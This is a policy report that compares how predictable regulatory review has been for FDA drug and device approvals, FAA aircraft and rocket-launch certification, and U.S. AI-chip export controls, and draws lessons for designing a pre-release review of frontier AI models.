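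Before phase 3, the company normally meets FDA officials to agree on the design of the final trials. The most important choice is the endpoint, the measured result that decides whether a trial has succeeded, such as how long patients survive in a cancer drug trial. The company can also ask for a written agreement on the design. Officials can later abandon that agreement only for limited reasons, such as a new scientific problem that bears on safety.

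The company then submits its application, with the trial results, the proposed label and a full account of how it makes the drug. The required contents are specific, down to the solvents used in making the active ingredient, and much the same for every drug. Officials take up to 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. If it is, specialist teams review each part and may ask for more information. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems that prevent approval.

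A company that the FDA refuses can fix the problems and apply again, so a refusal is often a delay of unknown length. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that the agency sends too many refusal letters for drugs it could eventually approve. Problems at the factory are a leading cause, even when the trial results are strong. The FDA has proposed meeting companies three to six months before they apply, to deal with such problems earlier.

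The meeting about endpoints does the most to make the decision predictable, because it takes place before the company pays for phase 3, usually the most expensive part, and settles in advance what a good result would look like. The standard application and the review deadline also help. The company still doesn't know whether its drug will work. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and investors accept those odds because most failures are caused by biology rather than by officials' decisions.

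### Fees in exchange for faster decisions

Before 1992, the FDA had no effective time limit for reviewing a new drug, and its critics complained more about delays than refusals. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let the agency charge companies for reviews and use the money to hire more staff. In return, the agency committed to goals for review times.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the current median approval time at 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones, which cover drugs that promise a significant medical advance. Comparing these medians with the earlier averages probably exaggerates the improvement a little, because a few very slow reviews raise an average but not a median.

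The FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start after the 60-day check, which explains the Chamber's figures of 12 and 8 months. In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the FDA charges $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data, 1.7% less than the year before, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Four of these fees would exceed the yearly budget that Sexton reports for CAISI.

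The fees and the goals were introduced together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall in review times. This matters for AI because Congress could easily write a deadline into a bill without funding the examiners needed to meet it.

If the FDA misses a review goal, the drug is not automatically approved, and no law punishes the agency. But the FDA's authority to collect fees expires every five years, and Congress looks at the agency's record before renewing it, so frequent delays would put the agency's budget at risk. None of the AI proposals uses this kind of pressure.

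*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to weigh the benefit of earlier access to drugs through faster reviews against the harm from unsafe drugs. An earlier version of the analysis, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), estimated that faster access had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit for the harm was about 56,000 years of life lost, based on drugs that companies had submitted under the Act and later withdrew for safety reasons. Some of those drugs would presumably have reached the market under slower reviews too.

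In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) estimate the gain to patients and companies at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The lowest gain is only slightly above the highest cost, so the conclusion that the gain exceeded the cost is sensitive to how much harm a few widely used drugs did. The painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, could alone affect the result considerably.

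In 2015 the Chinese government began a similar reform to clear a backlog of drug applications and cut waiting times, partly by copying American practice. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found that companies applied to begin many more trials in the categories of drugs where approvals sped up. The drugs themselves were not much more innovative, so faster decisions seem to have encouraged companies to run more trials of the kinds of drugs they were already developing.

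### Approvals just before the deadline

Officials who face a deadline may rush. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, tested this with his colleagues Zucker and Avorn. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline with the other drugs it approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 drugs approved near the deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. The rate for the other 216 drugs was 3%.

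The FDA objected that its own records disagreed with the team's data. Carpenter accepted that he and his colleagues had made mistakes, including leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said the agency had also missed many warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had problems (about 13 drugs), compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). At the 5% rate, about four of the drugs approved near the deadline would have had problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine drugs.

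Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. She told CTV News that it could also turn a drug down if there was any question about safety. Officials do have this choice, and a refusal meets the deadline just as an approval does. A hurried reviewer can therefore harm patients by approving a drug too soon or harm its maker by refusing a good one. Carpenter's comparison could detect only the first kind of mistake.

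It remains unclear whether the deadlines made approved drugs less safe. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that those drugs again had more safety problems. The researchers suspected that officials were cutting short the final discussions about warnings and how to manage risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reran the analysis with corrected data and extra variables, and the link between approval just before a deadline and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had an institutional reason to defend the agency, but Carpenter's earlier data did contain errors.

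A separate study published by the Cato Institute estimated that reviews rushed to meet informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or a year, cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. If so, officials hurry even when the law doesn't require it, and examiners of AI models would not necessarily take more care without a statutory deadline. The study suggests spreading approvals more evenly or re-examining some drugs from busy periods before the final decision. Re-examination would make rushed decisions safer but release dates less certain.

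### Why the first device of its kind waits longest

Stern's research on medical devices comes closest to a direct test of whether standardising a review reduces uncertainty, because she could compare applications before and after the FDA wrote down its criteria. She studied 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, approved over three decades. The FDA sorts devices into narrow types called product codes. The first device in a new code spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the first competitor to apply after its approval. From the second device on, companies faced no measurable delay for being early.

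Stern tested whether unfamiliar technology explained the delay by looking at cases where the FDA created a new code for a familiar kind of product. The agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984, and from 1997 it gave new codes to some redesigned versions. Reviewers already understood how defibrillators worked, so if unfamiliarity caused the delay, the first device in each later code should have been approved quickly. Among 183 heart devices, though, the first in a new code still waited five to seven months longer, and being the first of its technological kind made no detectable difference beyond that. But Stern had data on only eight kinds of device, and her estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of several months.

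She then looked at unclear criteria. Companies began applying in 2002 to sell medicine-coated stents, small metal tubes that hold an artery open. The FDA published its criteria for judging them only in 2008, after it had received five applications and approved four. It published similar guidance for three other groups of heart devices between 2008 and 2010, and the average wait fell in all four groups.

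| Device | Average wait before guidance (months) | Average wait after guidance (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine-coated stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Other stents for blood vessels | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Devices that treat irregular heartbeats by destroying tissue | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Waits might have fallen anyway as reviewers gained experience, so Stern matched each device in these groups with two similar heart devices for which the FDA had not published guidance. On this comparison, guidance cut the wait by 6.1 months, or 41%. MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* (2015) reports the same figure from her 2015 working paper. The abstract of the final journal article, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), states that published guidelines "meaningfully reduced" approval times but gives no number.

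The result favors a standard AI review, though the evidence is thin. Only 15 of the devices came after the guidance, and the FDA chose which products to write guidance for. Stern also measured companies' average wait, not how widely their waits varied, and a shorter average wait means less delay rather than less uncertainty. Delay and uncertainty probably fell together here, because device companies told Stern that unexpected FDA requests for extra information were a major source of uncertainty. Published criteria should make those requests rarer.

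Among 693 drugs, by contrast, Stern found that the first to treat a disease had a small advantage, with reviews taking about 2% longer for each later drug. Drug companies almost always run the same three phases of trials, whereas device companies can rely on several kinds of study, some without a matched comparison group. This fits the idea that a settled format protects the first applicant. But drugs also resemble each other more than devices do, so the format may not fully explain the difference.

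Stern estimated that the delay cost a pioneer at least $6.7 million in tied-up capital, about 7% of the $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market. Depending on how she defined small private firms, such firms made up between 7% and 17% of the pioneers in heart devices and between 14% and 23% of the followers. The difference is only weakly significant, but it is consistent with firms that have little money preferring to let someone else go first.

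For AI, the order of events in the stent case may matter more than the size of the effect. The FDA took six years to publish its criteria, and by then officials had learned from the companies that applied without them. If a new AI reviewer learned the same way, the first few developers would have to apply without published criteria, and later ones would benefit from what the reviewer learned. Congress could require criteria before the first review, although officials might then have to guess what to put in them.

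Faster reviews may also increase the risk to patients. In *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices*, Stern, Kramer and colleagues (2017) found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have reports of patient harm. This correlation does not show that guidance made reviews careless.

### Lighter review for established devices

Regulators can make a demanding review easier to pass by publishing the criteria, or they can demand less. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA required less of device makers. The agency puts devices in three classes. A company with a new high-risk device, in Class III, has to run clinical trials, which cost $75 million on average. In Class II, it has to show that its device is similar to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and takes about ten months. In Class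 I, it mainly has to register its factory. The FDA moves some products to a lower class once they have built up a safety record, as it did with everyday soft contact lenses in 1994.

Rogers compared device types that were moved to a lower class with similar types that were not. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and applications to the FDA roughly tripled, and many more firms entered the market. Small firms and firms with little regulatory experience increased their activity most. After a move from Class II to Class I, patent filings rose by 40%, and the prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by a quarter.

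Injuries did not rise significantly after the first kind of move, and reports of harm fell after the second. Rogers argues that this was because companies became more afraid of lawsuits. When these changes happened in the 1990s, FDA clearance protected manufacturers from many claims by injured patients, and products moved to Class I lost that protection. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, improved safety the most. Ball's plan to reward certified AI developers with protection from lawsuits could therefore weaken one of their reasons to be careful.

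Opponents of an AI review can fairly cite Rogers as evidence that the burden of a review discourages innovation. His results provide less evidence about predictability. The companies knew the Class III rules quite well and found them expensive, but they could not foresee when a device would move to a lower class. For soft contact lenses, that process took about ten years.

Rogers studied only established products with years of safety data. A frontier model is new by definition, so his results do not show that skipping the review would be safe. They do support reducing the requirements for older models once people have used them widely without serious harm, a step the main AI proposals barely cover.

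### The FDA becomes harder to predict

The FDA was unstable in 2025 despite its statute, guidance and review goals. In March, the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs, but said the cuts would not affect staff who review drugs and devices. Peter Marks, who led the centre for vaccines and gene therapies, resigned under pressure the same month. Vinay Prasad took over in May, left at the end of July and returned in August. George Tidmarsh resigned as director of the drug centre in November, and his successor, Richard Pazdur, announced his retirement three weeks after getting the job.

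Several companies then received decisions they said they had not expected. In July 2025, the FDA declined to approve Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma because it considered the trial inadequate. The company said officials had not raised these objections at their meetings during the review. Its shares fell by about three-quarters in a day. In November, uniQure announced that the agency no longer accepted its plan to compare patients in its Huntington's disease trial with records of untreated patients. The company believed officials had agreed to the plan a year earlier. Its shares fell by about half.

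In February 2026, the FDA declined to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because it objected to the vaccine the company had used for comparison. It reversed the decision about a week later.

These are mostly the companies' accounts, and a company has good reason to describe a refusal as a surprise. The officials may also have been right about the science, since a trial without a proper comparison group is weak evidence that a treatment works. A steep fall in a share price does not prove that the regulator acted unpredictably either, because a small company with one important product will lose much of its value after any refusal that investors thought unlikely.

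Still, a deadline removes only some of the uncertainty. Replimune got its answer on the day it was due but could not foresee the standard it would have to meet. The uniQure case is more worrying for supporters of an AI review, because agreeing on the evidence in advance is supposed to prevent such surprises. An informal understanding with officials can end when they change their minds or leave their jobs. A written agreement that officials could reopen only for stated reasons would protect an AI developer better.

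It is unclear how much the staff cuts affected reviews. Lachman Consultants (2026) suggested that the cuts might help explain the unusual fall in application fees, but thought a recovery in the number of applications might explain it instead. The Chamber's figures do not suggest that approvals have slowed badly.

The whole fee programme will lapse on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it. The FDA has published proposed terms for 2028 to 2032, as Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* explains, and the Chamber warns that a lapse could lead to longer reviews. The next agreement on device fees will focus on making reviews more consistent instead of shorter, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. For the previous three decades, the pressure had been for faster decisions.

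### What carries over to AI

An agency reviewing AI models could copy several of the FDA's practices. It could agree with a developer on the tests before the final training run, publish its criteria, and charge fees to pay for enough examiners. But much of what makes drug approval predictable comes from the nature of drugs.

A company applies to sell a drug for a particular condition, and the trials test it on patients who have that condition. Doctors can prescribe it for other purposes, but the FDA has a main use to judge. A general-purpose model has no main use, and its customers will find uses the developer never considered.

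A drug's formula stays the same, and the company needs FDA approval for major changes to how it makes the drug. A review of an AI model could soon be out of date because developers often change their models and safeguards.

In a drug trial, doctors can measure outcomes such as survival or blood pressure in enough patients to show whether the drug made a difference. A review of a frontier model would partly concern catastrophes that have never happened, so examiners would have to measure something else, such as how much the model helps a novice with a dangerous task. Examiners do not yet agree on the tests or the passing score.

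Patents make a long review easier for drug companies to bear. A drug patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and Congress lets companies recover up to five years of the time they lose to trials and review. A frontier model may have only months before a rival overtakes it. In Stern's data, the first device of its kind had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart devices, so a 7.2-month delay equaled 16% to 21% of that period. For a developer that expects to lead for six months, a 30-day review would take up about 17%. If every American competitor had to wait the same 30 days, though, the delay would mainly benefit foreign companies and any rivals that the law exempted.

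## Aircraft and rockets: certification negotiated with the regulator

An aircraft manufacturer negotiates many of its requirements with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each design, whereas drug companies all file much the same application. Amodei modelled his AI proposal on the FAA. The agency's record suggests that negotiation works fairly smoothly when a design resembles earlier ones and officials trust the manufacturer. If either condition is missing, approval can take years longer than planned.

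### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the approval process into seven phases, starting with a briefing on the proposed aircraft and a formal application. Officials then set the "certification basis", the list of rules that the particular design must meet.

An aircraft must normally meet the rules in force on the day its manufacturer applies for certification. The application stays valid for five years for a large airliner and three years for most other aircraft. A manufacturer that finishes within that time is largely protected from later rule changes, but one that takes longer may have to meet newer rules.

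When existing rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes "special conditions", extra requirements meant to make the feature as safe as the ordinary rules would. It can also grant an exemption, or accept a different design that is equally safe.

Next, the manufacturer proposes a means of compliance for each rule, such as a test, a calculation, an inspection or a simulation. Officials decide whether the method is sound and what result would be acceptable. Some targets are numerical. For example, a failure that would crash an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

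The main testing begins only after these agreements. Inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, and the manufacturer corrects any faults found in ground or flight tests. The FAA then issues the type certificate. Mass production requires a separate certificate, and officials examine the factory and its quality controls before issuing it.

Under Part 21 of the aviation regulations (eCFR), an applicant that shows compliance is "entitled" to its type certificate. Officials can still refuse if they find a feature that makes the aircraft unsafe, but not because they dislike the company. An AI statute could give developers the same entitlement, though it would mean little until somebody had written the requirements.

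The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf, a practice called delegation. These employees stay on the company's payroll while they act for the government. An older FAA planning guide recommends delegation as a way to free officials for the most critical safety questions. A later edition, *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification*, published by the manufacturers' association GAMA, went further and described a transition to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in a company's compliance work.

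### The 737 MAX: a trusted process fails

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s, so the company could keep following many older rules for the parts that had not changed. The FAA delegated most of the compliance work to Boeing's employees.

The update included new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's input. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training officials about how the software worked. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

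Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without the pilot. The agency must approve the employees who do delegated work and check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical systems to that company. The Act kept delegation because the FAA would have needed a far larger staff without it.

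Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification and had already waited far longer than the two versions that the FAA had approved.

| Version | First flight | FAA certification | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | About 13 months |
| MAX 9 | April 2017 | February 2018 | About 10 months |
| MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | About 8 years 5 months |
| MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | About 5 years 4 months |

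The FAA certified the MAX 7 (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*) and, about two months later, the MAX 10. *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026) reports that the Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first MAX 10 in 2027. Airlines had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s by the time it was certified, according to Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*, so the delay affected many companies' plans besides Boeing's.

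Stricter officials were only part of the reason for the delay. Boeing found that the engines' anti-icing system could overheat and damage the engine housing, and had to design a fix. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, which brought more scrutiny of the company's factories. The dates alone don't show how many months each cause added.

The reform law also created some uncertainty. It barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 unless the cockpit had a modern system for ranking warnings. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 lacked one, and neither was ready in time. For months Boeing did not know whether it could sell them. Congress waived the requirement that December in return for other safety improvements across the whole MAX fleet. The time limit for those improvements began with the MAX 10's approval, which is why *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported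 new requirements for aircraft that airlines already owned.

A statutory deadline had therefore threatened an entire product line until Congress changed its mind. Deadlines can apply to the company rather than the regulator, though supporters of an AI review usually think of them as protecting the applicant, as the FDA's review goals do.

### Air taxis: a product without a category

Joby and Archer, two California companies, are developing electric air taxis that take off vertically like a helicopter and then fly on wings like an aeroplane. The FAA had separate rules for small aeroplanes and helicopters. For several years it planned to certify winged air taxis as small aeroplanes, with special conditions for the unusual features.

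Joby had agreed with officials on a certification basis of this kind in 2020. In May 2022 the FAA decided instead to treat the aircraft as a "special class", for which it combines requirements from several existing rulebooks and adds new ones where they fall short. Joby had to revise its agreement, though much of the technical content carried over. The company said at the time that it did not expect the change to delay certification.

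The change also affected who could fly the aircraft and how. Rules for pilots and commercial operations depend on an aircraft's category, and the FAA did not finish the rules for this category until October 2024.

In June 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, blamed gaps in the regulations and disagreement inside the FAA for slow progress on air taxis. Officials had disagreed about which rules should apply, had no good way to settle the matter, and had communicated poorly with the companies. The gaps were probably unavoidable with a new kind of aircraft, but the FAA could have avoided the internal disagreement, which companies could do nothing about however carefully they prepared.

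The FAA published Joby's final requirements in March 2024 and Archer's in May. Joby had applied in 2018, so it spent about six years developing an aircraft before it had a final, public version of the rules. Investors continued to back it, including Toyota, which committed another $500 million in October 2024. But Joby's experience is a poor guide to what happens to smaller companies that can't raise money on that scale.

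In 2026, Joby still had "a finite amount of work" to do before it could begin the flight tests that count towards its certificate, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*. Archer did not have a type certificate at the end of 2025.

An FAA pilot programme allows the aircraft to fly before certification. Under it, Joby has made demonstration flights around Dallas and Fort Worth (Aviation Week's *Joby Begins eVTOL Demo Flights In Texas Under FAA’s eIPP*), and in October Joby and another manufacturer, Beta, flew in Florida (AIN's *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights* (2026)). Such flights let officials and companies learn about a novel product while its use is restricted. They are more like Anthropic's release of Mythos to a small group of partners than approval for general sale, and investors cannot infer from them when that approval will come.

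### Rocket launches: a reform meant to standardise

Since 1984, federal law has required a licence for private rocket launches. The FAA's space office mainly assesses how much danger a launch poses to the public, and doesn't certify that the rocket will reach orbit. The expected number of casualties must be no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch. An operator can estimate this from the rocket's chance of failure, where the debris would fall and how many people live there, but officials may still disagree with the estimate.

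The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) reports the FAA's view that the old licensing rules for single-use rockets were so detailed that new technology made them obsolete, while the separate rules for reusable rockets were too general to be clear. In 2018 President Trump ordered a simpler system that would "minimize uncertainty for taxpayers, investors, and private industry".

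The result was Part 450, a single rule for all launches and re-entries, which took effect in March 2021. It sets the level of safety an operator must reach, and the operator can either follow a government or industry standard or propose its own method for approval. One licence can cover many launches of a family of rockets from several sites. Operators can also apply in parts, so they learn early in development whether the FAA accepts a safety method.

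Federal law gives the FAA 180 days from accepting a licence application to decide on it. That period excludes the consultation every operator must go through first, and officials can pause the clock while they wait for missing information. If the agency runs late, it has to notify two committees of Congress, but the operator still has no licence.

A company may wait much longer than the FAA's 180-day limit, even when the agency meets it. Suppose a company spends a year in consultation, and officials then take 170 days on the clock and pause it for another 60. The company waits 365 + 170 + 60 = 595 days, but the FAA meets its deadline because only the 170 days count.

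This is why the FAA and the industry could give such different accounts of the same process. According to the Space Foundation, the head of the space office told a House hearing in 2024 that his office had decided 98% of accepted applications within 180 days and took 151 days on average to issue a new licence. He said only one application had run over. If that one was 2% of the total, there were about 50 applications, yet the agency had issued only six licences under Part 450 by then. Most of the 50 must have been for something else, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how the new rule performed.

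By June 2025, the Congressional Research Service had counted eight licences and one refusal under Part 450. Two of the licences had taken more than 180 days. According to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Industry Critical of the FAA for Space Launch Licensing Delays*, Dave Cavossa, president of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, argued that all the early licences took longer than that once the compulsory consultation was included. Cavossa represents the companies, but nobody had published an average for the consultation stage against which to check his claim. Companies' estimates of its length ranged from months to years.

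In February 2025 the leaders of the House Science Committee (2025) asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the licensing process. The FAA has launch companies lead the investigations of their own accidents, and in December 2023 GAO recommended that the agency develop criteria for when to allow this. GAO also found in 2024 that the space office regularly had fewer staff than authorised.

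Staff expertise matters more under a flexible rule, because operators may propose any method that meets the safety target and officials must be able to judge methods they have never seen. In 2023, an industry advisory group complained that FAA officials lacked this expertise and made up for it by demanding far more detailed paperwork, in formats the agency preferred. An operator that used the rule's flexibility therefore risked a longer review.

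FAA officials blamed incomplete applications and "growing pains", and predicted that reviews would get faster with practice. They seem to have been at least partly right. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket got its licence in 114 days, and the FAA (2026) had issued 14 Part 450 licences by the time the last operators moved over to the rule in March 2026. Regulators and launch companies on a panel covered by Aerospace America agreed that licensing had improved a lot. The American launch industry grew rapidly throughout, but Part 450 can't have contributed much to that growth, since SpaceX's Falcon 9 flew under an older licence for most of that time.

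By then the government had already decided to change the rule again. An August 2025 executive order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry*, directed the Transportation Department to reconsider Part 450 and to speed up or remove environmental reviews. FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026) announced a proposal in July to let the agency waive some environmental requirements. More proposals followed in November on the systems that end a failing flight and on the risks of re-entry, before a broader overhaul in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*).

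Most of these changes should make licensing cheaper and faster. But a company that completed its move to Part 450 in March 2026 may face a substantially different rule the following year. Launch companies may well think the savings are worth having a less durable rule.

### Whether AI reviews could work this way

Certification is most predictable for a variation on a known design and least predictable for a novel one. Many updates to frontier AI models are minor, and examiners could handle them much as the FAA handled the MAX 9. But the main reason to examine a model before release is that it may be able to do something dangerous that earlier models could not, and examiners would have the least precedent for judging such a model.

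Developers would also have a strong incentive to describe a new model as an update. Boeing gained a great deal from keeping the MAX close enough to the older 737 to be treated as an update, and passengers died because of the resulting lapse. Ball's question of which changes produce a new model therefore concerns safety as much as convenience.

The FAA deals with novelty by negotiating early, and an AI examiner could do the same. Before the final training run, a developer and the examiner could agree on a plan that sets out which dangers to test for, which methods are acceptable and what result would be good enough. An FAA guide to writing such plans for aircraft lists more predictable schedules, shorter reviews and fewer revisions among the potential benefits. The guide contains no measurements of these benefits, but the reasoning is the same as for the FDA's meetings about trial design.

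Slow negotiation is the obvious difficulty in applying this approach to AI models. Joby took six years to get from application to final requirements, and even its early agreement no longer held after the FAA changed the certification route. A negotiation one-tenth as long would still take about seven months, by which time the developer might be training the next model.

The examiner could avoid starting over with each model by agreeing on methods for a whole family of models, as Part 450 allows for rockets. The first negotiation would be slow, but later reviews would be much quicker. A start-up with a single model would benefit only if the terms were public. The FAA publishes its special conditions and invites comments on them, so Archer could read Joby's requirements before its own were final. If the examiner kept AI agreements private, as with the White House framework of August 2026, each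 newcomer would have to work out the standard for itself.

An early agreement would also have to bind the officials who made it. The FAA's practice of fixing the rules as of the application date is a reasonable model, but its five-year period is far too long for AI. Six months might be enough to cover a training run and a release. The agreement would need an exception for newly discovered dangers, and the certainty it gave developers would depend on the wording of that exception.

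A small AI office would have even more reason than the FAA to delegate reviews to developers, who know their own models best and pay far higher salaries. Delegation would make reviews faster as long as officials trusted the developers. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 suggest that after a serious failure, officials might take back the work, Congress might rewrite the rules, and even AI models with nothing wrong with them might be delayed.

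Certification also would not protect customers from losing a product they already use. Airlines lost the MAX for 20 months, whereas Fable's users lost access for less than three weeks. Unlike Fable's users, however, the airlines could see what changes the regulator proposed to require before the product could return. The FAA published the list in August 2020 and took public comments on it before lifting the grounding, so an airline could judge for itself how close Boeing was to meeting the requirements.

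## Semiconductors: an industry without safety approval but with changing export rules

No federal agency approves a chip's design for safety before a company sells it, though regulators do examine some products that contain chips, such as pacemakers. Semiconductors are therefore not an example of an industry that grew because its safety review was predictable.

The government does decide where American companies may sell their most powerful AI chips, and it has changed the rules repeatedly since January 2025. The industry therefore offers good evidence on the separate question of what happens to companies whose sales depend on officials' discretion.

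### Where the industry's predictability came from

Chipmakers could plan years ahead partly because they agreed on technical matters among themselves. Industry bodies such as JEDEC publish standards for memory chips, so a processor designer knows how another company's memory will connect to its product. From the 1990s until 2016, companies also shared a roadmap that described what chips would need over the next 15 years and listed unsolved manufacturing problems. This let toolmakers start work on a machine long before a chipmaker ordered it. The roadmap had no legal force, but a company that fell behind it risked losing customers.

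Customers also set tests. For example, carmakers expect chips to meet AEC-Q100, a standard written by a group of automotive electronics companies. In one of its tests, the manufacturer runs 77 chips from each of three production batches at high temperature for 1,000 hours, and none may fail. Supporters of an AI review want something similar, with a published method and a clear pass mark. But AEC-Q100 measures whether a chip keeps working, which is much easier to define than whether someone could misuse an AI model. Carmakers also have a strong reason to enforce the standard, because they pay for recalls. An AI developer's customers would have less reason to enforce one, because most victims of an AI-assisted attack would be other people.

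The government has mainly influenced the industry through trade rules and subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories, along with a 25% tax credit. Even the subsidies were subject to change. In August 2025, the government took about a tenth of Intel's shares in return for money it had mostly already awarded the company as grants.

### How the export rules changed

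On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) published the "AI diffusion" rule. It gave close allies nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips, capped sales to most other countries and kept the existing restrictions on China. It also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed AI models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, which wasted whatever companies had spent on preparing. Nvidia had opposed the rule and welcomed the reversal, which reduced its regulatory burden but also showed that companies could not rely on a published rule to last.

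The case of Nvidia's H20 chip was more expensive. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its performance limits in October 2023, and kept it below the new limits so that it would not need a licence. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the chip did need one. As with Anthropic's models 14 months later, officials informed the company directly instead of first publishing a rule.

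Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, which cut its gross margin from 71.3% to 61.0%. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia said that it had sold the chip with the previous administration's approval, that the chip had no market outside China, and that the new controls gave it no grace period to sell its stock. Its rival AMD expected a similar loss of up to $800 million on its own chip for China.

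The government began granting H20 licences in July. In August, the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement (Fortune, 2025). It was also legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. By late October, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the new licences (Game Industry Library, 2025). Beijing was by then discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, so American approval was no longer enough to secure sales.

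In April 2025, officials stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Eight months later, on 8 December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers there in return for 25% of the proceeds. The change may have been strategic, since some officials thought that selling China older American chips would keep its companies dependent on American technology. But a chipmaker could not have predicted it from the technical limits in the rules.

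The government collects its 25% through an import tariff. Nvidia explains in its August 2026 quarterly filing that each H200 must enter the United States for inspection before it goes to China, which makes it subject to the tariff. Taxing the chips on import presumably avoids the ban on export taxes. Nvidia could not pass any of the cost on to its customers.

### Approvals that did not become sales

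BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but House records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The Chinese government was restricting purchases, and Nvidia took another $0.4 billion charge for H200s it did not expect to sell.

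In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s under its own case-by-case import licences. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A sale therefore depended on two governments, and neither could guarantee the other's decision.

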